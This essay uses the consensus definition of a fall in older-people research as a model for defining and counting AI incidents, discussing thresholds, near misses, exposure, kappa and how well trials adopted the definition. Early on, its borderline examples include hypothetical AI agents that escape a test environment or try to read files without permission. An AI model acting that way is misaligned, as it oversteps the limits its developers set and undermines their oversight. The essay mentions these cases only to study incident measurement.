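# The consensus definition of a fall as a model for defining AI incidents

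## What is an event definition, and why does a count depend on it?

An event definition is a rule for deciding which occurrences count as the event being recorded. Any count of accidents, infections or crimes depends on such a rule, even if nobody has written it down. In 2005, the Prevention of Falls Network Europe (ProFaNE), a European Commission-funded collaboration of clinicians, researchers and members of the public, reached a consensus definition of a fall for research on older people. The network's paper, *Development of a common outcome data set for fall injury prevention trials* (2005), explains that trials had defined their cases differently, which hindered meta-analysis, the pooling of results from many trials.

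People who count harmful events involving AI systems have no such agreement. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025.

### Borderline falls and borderline incidents

A patient who trips and lands on the floor has clearly fallen. It is harder to decide whether to count a patient who slides from a chair to the floor, stumbles and ends up propped against a wall, or faints. In a focus group for *CHRONOFALLS*, a study of falls in hospitals, one member of the nursing staff said that cases of patients slipping off the couch onto the floor hadn't really been considered.

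Researchers have not defined falls uniformly either. Hauer, Lamb and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic review of definitions and methods of measuring falls*, compared the definitions in 90 publications from randomised trials. Some trials counted a fall only if the body touched the ground or floor, while others accepted contact with a wall or furniture. Many excluded falls that followed fainting or a seizure, and some explicitly included them. American hospitals that report to the National Database of Nursing Quality Indicators use a longer definition, which *Clinical Impact of an Analytic Tool for Predicting the Fall Risk* reproduces. It includes fainting and coming to rest against a counter or another person. Dropping back onto a bed or chair while trying to stand counts only if the patient is injured.

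Suppose a ward has thirteen mishaps in a month. The figures are invented, but the rules in the columns are of the kinds just described.

| What happened | Mishaps | Floor contact only, fainting excluded | Floor contact only, any cause | US nursing database rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips and lands on the floor | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slides from a chair to the floor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stumbles and comes to rest against a wall | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
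| Faints and lands on the floor | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Drops back onto the bed, unhurt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Falls counted** | | **7** | **10** | **12** |

A ward that switched from the first rule to the last would report about 70% more falls without a single extra mishap.

AI systems also produce borderline cases. A chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice, and the user ignores it. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer) gets out of its developer's test environment but damages nothing outside it. Another agent tries to copy files it has no permission to read, and a security control blocks the attempt. The count may well be zero if an incident requires actual harm, but it may be three if potential harm is enough. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) showed that most policy definitions require harm to have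 happened, while broader ones, such as that of the public AI Incident Database, also include near harm.

Counting AI incidents raises a problem that counting falls mostly does not. A fall happens to one person at one moment, but a faulty model can repeat the same failure with thousands of users. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether the repeats count as one incident or many. This choice can affect the count more than any other choice in the definition. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found twelve matching entries for 2025. Some entries described whole populations of users, so the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances.

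Laws in the European Union and California require certain companies to report incidents to public authorities. Users, journalists and researchers can submit cases to independent databases, whose editors decide what to publish. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes among mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting by individuals and groups, and "citizen" reporting by the public and the press.

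### Thresholds and ascertainment

A reporting threshold is the level of harm or risk above which somebody must report an event. It depends on an event definition but doesn't change what counts as an event. A fall without injury is still a fall, even where a hospital wants reports only of injuries. Financial regulation has some of the clearest thresholds. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, which use measurable levels such as 100,000 affected clients or a financial impact above €100,000.

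Staff may also apply their own threshold for reporting. Australian guidelines called for an incident report after every hospital fall, with or without injury. *Documentation of in-hospital falls on incident reports* (Haines, Cornwell and colleagues, 2008) asked staff at seven Queensland hospitals what made them more or less likely to file a report, and 212 answered. Only a few of their comments expressed a principle of reporting every fall, while 66 indicated that staff would be more inclined to report if the patient was injured. The guidelines had come out just before the survey, so staff may not have adjusted to them yet. Still, it would have been wrong to read those hospitals' totals as counts of all falls.

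Ascertainment is how people find and record events, such as through diaries, interviews, case notes, computer logs or news reports. In *Measuring falls events in acute hospitals*, Hill, Hoffmann and colleagues compared three methods among the same patients over fourteen months. Together the methods found 245 falls. Case notes contained 226 of them, the hospitals' incident reporting systems 185, and the patients' own reports 147. Incident reports were more likely to miss a patient's later falls than the first, so a hospital relying on them would underestimate how often patients fall again. The differences can be larger outside hospitals. Hauer and colleagues cite evidence that routine health records in the community capture fewer than 20% of the falls that patients report.

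A count of AI incidents depends heavily on whether software or people notice the problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that counted only its monitors' alerts would have missed those incidents. Public databases miss different kinds of incidents because they draw on news coverage, which favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English, as Mengesha and colleagues note.

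### Near misses, severity scales and taxonomies

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Falls researchers have a related idea, the near-fall. *Beyond patient education*, a study of patients and caregivers in Chinese hospitals, describes a near-fall as feeling about to fall but regaining balance, and combines falls and near-falls into a single outcome. Combining them can change a trial's conclusion. Hauer and colleagues discuss a trial of tai chi in which the exercise had a statistically significant effect when near-falls counted as falls. The result would have been less favourable without them.

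The two terms don't match exactly. A person who lands on the floor unhurt has still had a fall, because falls researchers look at where the body ends up and treat injury separately. Under an AI definition that requires harm, the equivalent event would be at most a near miss. Requiring harm can therefore make the count much smaller, since most events tend to be harmless. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

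Severity scales grade events by how much harm they did, after somebody has counted them. The Hopkins Falls Grading Scale, as adapted in *Reduction in Fall Rate in Dementia Managed Care Through Video Incident Review*, puts near-falls at grade 1, falls that need no medical examination at grade 2, and falls that need medical attention at higher grades. Adding up all the grades therefore brings near-falls back into the total. With AI, the grade also depends on what counts as one event. Gomez and colleagues consider the non-consensual sexual images that people made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. They argue that a single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while the pattern across millions of images reaches 4 or 5.

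A taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting things already counted. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, includes a codebook for sorting them by where the harm first arose: in the system's own output, in the way people used or encountered the system, or in something wider such as the labour market or the environment. A wrong output that harmed the person it concerned goes in the first category, and a working system that someone used against another person goes in the second. Neither category determines whether the case should have been counted among the 1,901. One database can therefore use several taxonomies, but conflicting definitions cause problems because, as Sidhu and colleagues observe, a legal definition determines who has obligations.

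### Exposure

Exposure is the amount of time or use over which events could occur. It supplies the denominator that turns a count into a rate. Hospitals commonly use patient days, and *The Box-Cox power transformation on nursing sensitive indicators* gives the standard formula:

fall rate = (number of falls × 1,000) ÷ number of patient days

A ward with 12 falls in 3,000 patient days has a rate of 4 falls per 1,000 patient days. A larger ward with 20 falls in 10,000 patient days has more falls but a lower rate, 2 per 1,000.

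AI developers and regulators rarely have such a simple public denominator, and the lack of one can reverse a conclusion. In the self-harm case, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many chatbot conversations US users had in which they sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They took OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that share to US users of all chatbots. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot replied badly.

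| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | about 1.7 times as many |
| Estimated relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful replies per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | down by almost half |

These estimates suggest that more people received a harmful reply in 2025 but that each relevant conversation was safer, although chatbots look six times worse if judged by the database entries alone. The estimates are rough because they assume that people use other chatbots as they use ChatGPT and that those chatbots respond about as well. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, their model gave a 58.6% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, and left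 31.6% unclassifiable.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two people can read the same definition and still classify a case differently. Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

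Suppose two coders read 100 news reports and decide whether each describes an AI incident. Both say yes to 45 and both say no to 35. The first coder alone says yes to 5, and the second alone to 15. They agree on 80 reports, so pₒ = 0.80. The first coder says yes to 50 reports in all and the second to 60. By chance they would both say yes to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the reports and both say no to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so pₑ = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

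The correction matters most for rare events. If each coder had picked only 10 reports, with none in common, they would still have agreed on 80 of the 100, but kappa would have been about −0.11.

Agreement between different records of falls can be modest. *The Resident Assessment Instrument-Minimum Data Set 2.0 quality indicators*, a review of measures of care quality, describes a comparison of the falls that care staff entered in a standard assessment with those in medical charts. The two records agreed in 65% of cases over a 30-day window, with a kappa of 0.29, and in 75% over 180 days, with a kappa of 0.5.

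A definition alone may do little to make people classify events consistently. In *Inconsistency in classification and reporting of in-hospital falls* (2009), 446 hospital staff watched 14 video scenarios and judged whether each showed a fall, but reached no consensus on five. They were then given a definition, either the World Health Organization's or a custom one, and watched the videos again. Agreement rose only marginally, and staff were no more or less willing to file a report. This was a light intervention, and training with worked examples might help more.

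### Where AI incident proposals look for models

Nobody appears to have proposed the fall definition as a model for AI incidents. Published proposals draw mostly on aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. McGregor (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, using aviation as the example of a mature industry that collects records of its failures. CSET drew on healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew on aviation, road safety and cybersecurity. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes cybersecurity as perhaps the most relevant field, because it also deals with widespread software and with intangible harms such as leaks of private information. Wei and Heim drew on the widest range, with nine industries including dams and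 pesticides.

Some work comes closer. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes how it reviewed various industries' definitions of incidents before proposing its own terms. Mengesha and colleagues borrow two ideas from epidemiology, which includes falls research: standardised case definitions and the separation of harm from exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies statistical methods from disease surveillance to AI incident counts, with the caveat that counts from news stories reflect patterns of reporting more than true rates.

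The aviation and cybersecurity precedents mainly concern who reports, to whom and with what protection. Falls researchers instead had to agree on what to count before they could pool their trials properly, and they had no regulator to decide it for them.

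## How did falls researchers come to agree on one definition?

Falls researchers began by finding out how trials already defined a fall. Working for ProFaNE, Hauer and colleagues repeated the literature search behind the Cochrane review of fall prevention, a large systematic summary of the evidence. They found 90 papers from randomised trials published up to January 2005. Two reviewers independently noted how each paper's researchers defined and recorded falls, and a third settled disagreements. Hauer and colleagues published their review in 2006, a few months after the consensus, but ProFaNE had already used the findings to prepare its recommendations.

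### What 90 trials counted as a fall

Almost half of the papers, 44, gave no definition at all. Their authors had apparently taken the meaning of the word for granted. Nine papers cited a definition from a group of trials called FICSIT, and eight cited one from the Kellogg working group. Another 28 definitions differed from one another or had no reference. (These figures add up to 89, and the review does not account for the remaining paper.)

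The Kellogg International Work Group on the Prevention of Falls by the Elderly published a definition in 1987 that excluded falls that followed a violent blow, loss of consciousness, sudden paralysis or an epileptic seizure. In 1993, researchers on the FICSIT trials (Frailty and Injuries: Cooperative Studies of Intervention Techniques) described a common database. They had planned in advance to pool their results, so they needed a shared definition more than a decade before ProFaNE did.

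Neither definition became a standard. Researchers who cited one of them often changed it. Hauer and colleagues list 11 papers that did so, which leaves perhaps six papers out of 90 that used one of the two best-known definitions unchanged.

The definitions all required a person to come to rest at a lower level, but they differed on most other points, including whether walls and furniture counted. Researchers described intent with words such as "unintentional", "inadvertent", "involuntary" and "accidental", which do not cover quite the same cases. For example, a woman who feels dizzy and lowers herself to the floor does so intentionally, but she may have had little choice.

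Researchers disagreed about whether to count falls caused by fainting, seizures, other symptoms of disease, hazards in the surroundings, or outside forces such as a collision. Those who wanted to include or exclude particular causes used five to eight criteria for this, in addition to their criteria for movement and place. Researchers also disagreed about the potential for injury.

Methods of recording falls varied just as much. In 38 of the 90 papers, participants noted falls as they happened, on calendars, diaries or postcards. In 24, researchers asked participants to recall falls over periods from one week to four years. Another 16 used routine records, and 12 gave too little information to tell. Only three papers reported how well participants had kept up with the main reporting system, and response rates ranged from 48% to 83%.

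No paper explained how researchers had instructed or trained the participants, who in many trials decided what to write down. A paper might have carefully defined a fall to exclude seizures and collisions, while the people filling in the calendars had never seen the definition. A few trials had experts check the reports afterwards. In one, by Buchner and colleagues, a review committee that did not know which group each person belonged to rejected only a few of the reported falls.

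### The tai chi trial

Only two of the 90 papers examined whether a different definition changed the results, and both found that it did. One was the tai chi trial in which near-falls affected the outcome. Wolf and colleagues published it in 1996 as *Reducing frailty and falls in older persons*. They recruited 200 people aged 70 or over (average age 76) who lived in the community. The trial was mainly about frailty, and falls were a secondary outcome.

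*Summary Table of Studies Investigating Whether Regular Physical Activity Reduces Rates*, which adapts a book chapter by Robertson and Campbell, describes the three groups. The 72 people in the tai chi group took a 45-minute class twice a week for 15 weeks and were told to practise at home twice a day. Another 64 had one-to-one balance training on a computerised system once a week. The 64 people in the control group met for an hour each week to discuss topics of interest to older people.

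*Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Tai Chi for Improving Balance* (Wu, 2002) reports 56 falls in the tai chi group, 76 in the balance training group and 77 in the control group. That is about 0.8 falls per person with tai chi and 1.2 in each of the other groups, a difference of roughly 35%. Wolf and colleagues published a larger effect, a 47.5% reduction in the risk of multiple falls after adjusting for risk factors. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk of falling between groups over time, was 0.525 (95% confidence interval 0.321 to 0.860), where 1 would mean no difference.

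An adjustment in that direction makes sense because the tai chi group started at a disadvantage, with about 42% of its members having fallen in the previous year, compared with 31% to 34% in the other groups. The length of follow-up is less clear. Wu gives it as 164 to 171 days, but the summary table lists 7 to 20 months, so converting the counts to yearly rates would be unwise.

Hauer and colleagues use the trial as their example of why researchers needed to standardise where a fall ends. They give no figure for the analysis without near-falls, so the less favourable result could still have been statistically significant. Wu also reports a ratio of 0.63 for tai chi from the 1995 meta-analysis of the FICSIT trials, a smaller effect than 0.525 but still significant. The two analyses may have differed in more than their definition of a fall. The trial is therefore good evidence that the definition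 affected the size of the benefit, but weaker evidence that it determined whether there was a benefit.

It is hard to predict how counting near-falls will change a result. If tai chi makes people steadier, they may have fewer stumbles as well as fewer falls, and counting both gives researchers more events to analyze. But tai chi might also help people recover after they trip. Some falls would then become near-falls, and a combined count would not show the improvement. A researcher who chose the definition after seeing the data could pick the one that made tai chi look more effective.

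### Do researchers need to exclude "unavoidable" falls?

Some researchers excluded falls caused by collisions or seizures because counting them seemed to judge an exercise programme on events outside its control. Such a programme can strengthen weak legs, but it probably can't stop a cyclist from knocking somebody over.

Hauer and colleagues reject this reasoning for randomised trials. Because these trials assign people to the programme at random, falls that the programme cannot prevent should occur about equally often in both groups and so should not create a false difference between them. Hauer and colleagues concede that leaving these falls out makes the effect look bigger, so researchers can run smaller trials. But somebody then has to judge which falls were unavoidable, and that judgement can introduce bias.

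To illustrate the trade-off, suppose two groups of equal size take part in a trial for the same length of time, and the exercise programme prevents 30% of the falls that exercise can influence.

| | Control group | Exercise group | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls that exercise can influence | 80 | 56 | 0.70 | 24 |
| Other falls | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| **All falls** | **100** | **76** | **0.76** | **24** |

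The programme prevents 24 falls whichever definition the researchers use. Only the ratio changes. In general, if *p* is the share of the control group's falls that exercise can influence, and *r* is the ratio for those falls alone, then:

ratio for all falls = 1 − *p*(1 − *r*)

Here the ratio is 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76. The smaller *p* is, the closer the ratio is to 1 and the harder the effect is to detect. If falls happened independently of one another, a trial that counted all of them would need about 29% more participants than one that counted only the first row, which is a real cost for a research team with a fixed budget.

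Suppose the assessor knows who took part in the exercise programme and believes it works. The assessor reclassifies five doubtful cases among the exercise group's 56 "avoidable" falls as unavoidable. The ratio for avoidable falls drops from 0.70 to 0.64, although nobody is any safer. The ratio for all falls stays at 0.76 because reclassifying falls doesn't change the total.

The argument for counting every fall is strong, but less so in small trials, because randomisation balances the groups only on average. One participant with frequent seizures could, by chance, add many falls to one group. Researchers can deal with this by recruiting more people or by reporting how many people fell as well as how many falls occurred.

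Another reason to count all falls is that a programme may influence falls that seem unrelated to it. People who feel fitter, for example, may go out more and collide with cyclists more often. The extra collisions would be a side effect of the programme, and a definition that excluded them would hide that effect.

More importantly, the argument depends on random assignment, so it does not carry over to comparisons between two hospitals or two AI developers, whose patients or users were not assigned at random. If one hospital treats far more people with epilepsy, its total will be higher for that reason alone. A broad definition can still be the right choice there, but anyone comparing the totals has to account for the difference in some other way.

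### How the network reached agreement

Copsey, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *Appraising the uptake and use of recommendations*, describe three phases. Experts first met to agree on the domains, or broad areas of measurement, that every trial should cover. They chose falls, injuries from falls, physical activity, the psychological consequences of falling, and health-related quality of life. Researchers then did systematic reviews to find out which measures trials were using and how good those measures were. Finally, experts at a two-day international meeting used a modified nominal group technique to agree on recommendations for each domain.

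In a nominal group, members typically rate or rank the options privately, discuss the results with a facilitator, and then rate the options again. The private ratings make it harder for a senior or talkative member to dominate. The main alternative, the Delphi method, usually collects opinions through several rounds of questionnaires, so participants don't have to meet.

Some of the same researchers used a nominal group again for the 2011 taxonomy. Lamb, Becker and colleagues (2011), in *Reporting of complex interventions in clinical trials*, explain that they preferred this method to Delphi because it let experts discuss their differences. They also fixed the questions beforehand and used independent facilitators. Discussion seems especially useful for a definition, since two people can vote for the same sentence while imagining different cases.

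The network also agreed on practical limits, which Copsey and colleagues reproduce in a table, *Summary of recommendations from the Prevention of Falls Network Europe (ProFaNE) consensus*. The measures had to suit older people living in the community, and the experts had to consider cost and ease of use in a wide range of countries. These conditions favoured a short definition that a person could apply at home without a medical examination. Hauer and colleagues likewise recommended a broad definition without exclusions, simple enough for people recording their own falls. Staff could later sort the falls by time, place or activity.

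### What the definition includes

Under the ProFaNE definition, a fall is "an unexpected event in which the participants come to rest" on the ground, the floor or a lower level. Each part of that wording settled an old disagreement, though not always completely.

The phrase "unexpected event" replaced the various words for intent. A man who kneels to look under his bed has not fallen, since he meant to end up there. "Unexpected" is less clear when people fall often. Someone with advanced Parkinson's disease may fall most days and half expect to, and a nurse watching them stand up may expect it too. Hauer and colleagues point out that words like "unexpected" describe a fall from an observer's point of view. People who fall are more likely to talk about stumbling, slipping or tripping, and researchers had hardly studied the difference.

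The word "participants" ties the definition to research. In a trial, researchers have a list of the people they are following and know when each person joined and left. They therefore know whose falls to look for and over what period, which is much of what they need to calculate a rate.

"Come to rest" excludes near-falls. A woman who trips on the stairs, grabs the rail and stays on her feet has not come to rest anywhere lower. Under this wording, Wolf and colleagues could still have recorded near-falls but would have had to report them separately.

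The list of places does not include a wall, so a trial using the ProFaNE definition would not count somebody who stumbles and ends up leaning against one. "Lower level" is the vaguest part. It clearly covers a person who slips down three stairs and ends up sitting on the fourth. It is harder to say whether it covers a person who tries to stand and drops back onto the bed, because the bed is lower than a standing position but is also where the person started. For the ward with thirteen mishaps in the previous section, the ProFaNE definition gives 10 falls if the bed does not count as a lower level and 11 if it does.

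The consensus definition does not mention the cause of the fall. By contrast, a definition that Copsey and colleagues found in one of the later trials excluded falls due to "sudden-onset paralysis, epileptic seizures, or overwhelming external forces". It covered other sudden, unintentional changes of position in which a person landed on an object, the floor or the ground. The table applies both definitions to some ordinary cases.

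| What happened | ProFaNE definition | Definition with exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Trips on a rug and lands on the floor | Fall | Fall |
| Faints and lands on the floor | Fall | Fall |
| Has an epileptic seizure and lands on the floor | Fall | Not a fall |
| Ends up on the ground after a collision with a cyclist | Fall | Not a fall if the force was "overwhelming" |
| Trips and lands on a low table | Depends on "lower level" | Fall |
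| Stumbles, grabs a rail and stays upright | Not a fall | Not a fall |
| Kneels to look under the bed | Not a fall | Not a fall |

Distinguishing the second row from the third requires knowing why the person collapsed. An older man who was alone and remembers only waking up on the floor may not know. The ProFaNE definition lets researchers count his fall anyway and look into the cause afterwards.

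Copsey and colleagues also found a much shorter alternative, "any incident that brings a person down to the ground against their will". Like the ProFaNE definition, it has no list of excluded causes, so it is closer to that definition than the longer alternative is.

The definition also doesn't require an injury. If it did, the number of falls counted would depend partly on how fragile people were. Two women might trip in the same way on the same carpet, and only the one with osteoporosis would break her wrist. Such a count would make it hard to judge a programme that improved balance but not bone strength. Leaving injury out lets researchers measure how often people fall separately from how badly they get hurt.

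A drawback of a broad definition is that a total combining falls from seizures, collisions and loose rugs gives a hospital or a family little idea of what to fix. The recommendation to sort falls afterwards addresses this only if someone records the details of each fall when it happens.

### The rules for collecting and reporting falls

Along with the definition, the network recommended how researchers should ask about falls, when to record them and how to report the results.

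Researchers ask participants whether, in the past month, they have had "any fall including a slip or trip" in which they lost their balance and landed on the floor, the ground or a lower level. Participants do not need to read the definition. The question uses the words people use themselves and prompts them to mention slips and trips they might not think of as falls.

Unlike the definition, the question mentions loss of balance and does not require the event to be unexpected. A person who faints or rolls out of bed while asleep may reasonably answer that they did not lose their balance, though both events fit the definition. Researchers who want to count such events may have to ask another question.

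Participants should record falls every day, such as in a diary or on a calendar, and report to the researchers at least once a month. The researchers then telephone or visit to fill in missing data and ask about the details. This way, participants don't have to remember a fall for long, even if the trial runs much longer. The network recommended 12 months of follow-up because many programmes take time to work.

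Keeping a diary can change how many falls people report. Hauer and colleagues cite evidence that people with diaries report substantially more falls than people without them. This matters little in a randomised trial as long as both groups keep the same kind of diary. But it would distort a comparison between a trial that used diaries and one that relied on memory, even if both used the exact ProFaNE definition.

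The network asked researchers to report the number of falls, the numbers of people who fell, did not fall or fell frequently, the rate of falls per person-year, and the time to the first fall. Before this, researchers had mostly chosen for themselves which results to report. In the review by Hauer and colleagues, 70% of papers reported how many people fell and 61% reported how many falls occurred, but only 18% reported the time to the first fall.

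A programme can reduce the number of falls without reducing the number of people who fall. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 30 fall once in a year and 10 fall three times, which makes 60 falls and 40 people who fell. A programme then helps the 10 frequent fallers so that each falls only once a year. The number of falls drops by a third, to 40, but the number of people who fell is still 40. A trial that reported only the number of people who fell would seem to show that the programme had no effect.

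The experts wanted trials to measure physical activity but concluded that they needed more research before recommending a method. They also advised against adjusting the main analysis of falls for activity. The fall rate therefore uses time as its measure of exposure, although a person who walks for two hours a day has more opportunities to fall than one who stays in a chair. A programme that encouraged people to walk more could make each hour of walking safer and still leave the yearly rate unchanged.

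They also asked for the absolute difference in risk between groups. As the exercise programme example showed, an absolute difference in falls can stay the same when changing the definition changes the ratio. A health service can also use the absolute difference to estimate how many falls it might prevent.

Injury became a separate outcome, and the recommended measure is the number of X-ray-confirmed fractures of the limbs, shoulders or hips per person-year. Many earlier trials had defined falls by the use of medical services, such as doctor visits or hospital admissions. Hauer and colleagues advised against this for international comparisons because access to care differs between countries.

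Fractures confirmed by X-ray are less open to dispute than injuries judged "serious", but they are a narrow measure that leaves out head injuries, even fatal ones. Fractures are also much rarer than falls, so a trial needs many more participants to show that a programme prevents them. *Development of a common outcome data set for fall injury prevention trials* notes that earlier trials had generally been too small to detect an effect on injuries, so it was unclear whether programmes that reduced falls also reduced serious harm. Measuring injuries separately from falls made this uncertainty clear, but larger trials were needed to resolve it.

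### The taxonomy of 2011

ProFaNE later produced another consensus document, the ProFaNE taxonomy, which classifies programmes for preventing falls. It does not classify or define falls. The definition of a fall comes from the 2005 paper.

Researchers needed the taxonomy because pooling trials required a shared way to describe interventions as well as a shared outcome. Two teams might count falls the same way while one tested a weekly exercise class and the other combined home visits, eye tests and changes to medication. If both called their programmes "multifactorial", a reader could not tell what had worked or repeat it elsewhere.

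Lamb and colleagues began with a draft framework by a small group of investigators, which a meeting of 50 academics and practitioners approved in Manchester in 2004. The group then developed the categories using 28 published trials and kept another 27 aside for testing. A panel of 33 experts from Europe, North America and Australasia, including doctors, nurses, physiotherapists, psychologists and statisticians, met over two days. They considered, among other things, whether the scheme was complete, whether it could accommodate future programmes, and whether authors could realistically report so much information. They kept only the categories they thought most important.

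The result has four domains:

- **Approach** covers the aims of the programme and how researchers selected people for it.
- **Base** covers where they found the participants, where the programme took place and who delivered it.
- **Components** covers the assessments they used and how they combined different measures.
- **Descriptors** covers the content of the programme itself and what the control group received.

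The recording form, *Taxonomy to classify and describe fall-prevention interventions*, consists mostly of boxes to mark yes or no. For the trial by Wolf and colleagues, a coder would mark tai chi as a type of supervised exercise, in the same category as qi gong, dance and yoga. The coder would also enter the length and frequency of the classes and mark that the control group had group sessions. Fainting appears on the form only as a characteristic that researchers might use to select participants.

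Lamb and colleagues tested whether people could use the taxonomy consistently. Five practitioners who had not helped develop it tried an early version on the 27 reserved trials. The team treated a kappa below 0.41 as a sign that a section or its instructions needed revision. Two reviewers then independently applied the final version to ten randomly chosen trials. Of their kappa values, 90.3% were above 0.80, which the paper classes as very good agreement, and 6.5% were below 0.20, which it classes as poor.

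The paper's summary describes agreement as good to excellent for all items, which is hard to reconcile with the 6.5%. This may be partly because most boxes on the form stay empty, and kappa can be very low for rare choices even when two people agree on nearly everything. One real disagreement about a single component can therefore produce a poor score, but that disagreement could still be important to somebody trying to copy the programme.

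The high scores also warrant caution because both reviewers were among the paper's authors and ten trials is a small sample. Practitioners with only the manual to guide them might have agreed less often, and Lamb and colleagues called for further independent evaluation.

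## Did the agreed definition make fall studies comparable?

The agreed definition made fall studies only partly comparable. Most trials that cite ProFaNE use its definition and record falls daily, but they measure injuries in many ways. It is also hard to tell how much the definition helped, because reviewers were already pooling fall trials before 2005 and rely heavily on other safeguards.

### What trials that cited ProFaNE did

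Copsey and colleagues searched three databases and found 464 articles that had cited the 2005 paper by mid-January 2015. Almost half were observational studies, and many others were reviews, editorials or papers about methods. Only 81 concerned randomised trials, and some of those were protocols, pilot studies or second papers about the same trial. That left 34 completed trials of fall prevention in older people, with a median of 233 participants.

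The paper concludes that the recommendations had a limited effect on how trials reported their results. Two of its five authors, Sarah Lamb and Clemens Becker, had helped to write the recommendations, so they had some reason to hope for a larger effect.

Of the 34 trials, 32 reported falls and 16 reported injuries from falls.

| Recommendation | Trials that reported following it |
|---|---|
| Use the ProFaNE definition | 24 of 32 |
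| Have participants record falls daily | 26 of 32 |
| Collect the records at least monthly | 19 of 32 |
| Telephone or visit to fill in missing data | 19 of 32 |
| Ask the recommended question about falls | 0 of 32 |
| Report the fall rate per person-year | 16 of 32 |
| Report the absolute difference in risk | 1 of 32 |
| Report X-ray-confirmed limb, shoulder or hip fractures per person-year | 0 of 16 |

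The trial reports probably understate how often researchers asked the recommended question. None of the reports gave the exact wording used, so some teams may have asked it without saying so.

Researchers seem to have followed the recommendations most closely where these resembled existing practice. Copsey and colleagues note that the recommended definition and very similar ones were in use before ProFaNE. By contrast, only one of the seven trials that measured people's confidence about not falling used the recommended questionnaire, and the network had acknowledged that this questionnaire needed more work. The network had not recommended a measure of physical activity, and eight trials used eight different ones.

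Still, these trials look more alike than the 90 earlier papers that Hauer and colleagues reviewed.

| | 90 papers up to January 2005 | 32 trials that cited ProFaNE |
|---|---|---|
| Share using or citing the most popular definition | 10% | 75% |
| Participants recorded falls as they happened | 42% | 81% |
| Reported how many people fell | 70% | 81% |
| Reported how many falls occurred | 61% | 78% |
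| Reported the time to the first fall | 18% | 25% |

This comparison is biased in ProFaNE's favor, because a team that reads and cites a paper on how to measure falls is probably more careful than average and might have kept good records anyway. Seven of the 34 trials had an author who had worked on the recommendations. As a fairer test, Copsey and colleagues suggest reviewing trials from before and after 2005, whether or not they cite the paper.

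### How many trials cited the recommendations

To estimate how widely researchers knew of the recommendations, Copsey and colleagues used a Cochrane review of fall prevention among people living at home, which included 73 trials published from 2006 to 2011. Only 15 of these trials (21%) cited ProFaNE. The share rose from 17% in the first two years to 25% in the last two. Some of the earliest trials may have been under way before the recommendations came out.

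The Cochrane review did not cover later trials, so Copsey and colleagues extrapolated their number, assuming about 20 a year, or 180 from 2006 to 2014. They had found 26 that cited ProFaNE, which is 14% of the estimated total.

The paper says the recommendations were "used" in about one seventh of trials, but this figure is based on citations, which are a poor measure of use. If three quarters of the 26 trials that cited the recommendations used the definition, that is about 20 trials, or 11% of the total. The study doesn't show how many of the other 154 used it, so the true share could be anywhere from 11% to 97%. Some researchers in those trials may have copied the wording from a colleague's trial, or cited the review by Hauer and colleagues instead.

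Citation rates also varied by region. Copsey and colleagues estimate that 16% of studies from the UK and the rest of Europe cited the recommendations, compared with 12% from Australia and New Zealand, 7% from Asia and none from elsewhere. Most members of the consensus group came from the regions with higher rates.

### How reviewers pool trials

Reviewers usually pool fall trials by combining rate ratios. A trial's rate ratio is the fall rate in the group that received the programme divided by the rate in the control group, so a ratio below 1 favours the programme. In the simplest version of the calculation, more precise trials get more weight:

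ln(pooled ratio) = Σ wᵢ ln(ratioᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is 1 divided by the square of the standard error of ln(ratioᵢ). Suppose one trial has a ratio of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.10, and another has a ratio of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.20. Their weights are 100 and 25, and the pooled ratio is about 0.74.

The formula gives a combined result whether or not the two teams meant the same thing by a fall. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the trials are similar enough to combine and how far to trust each one.

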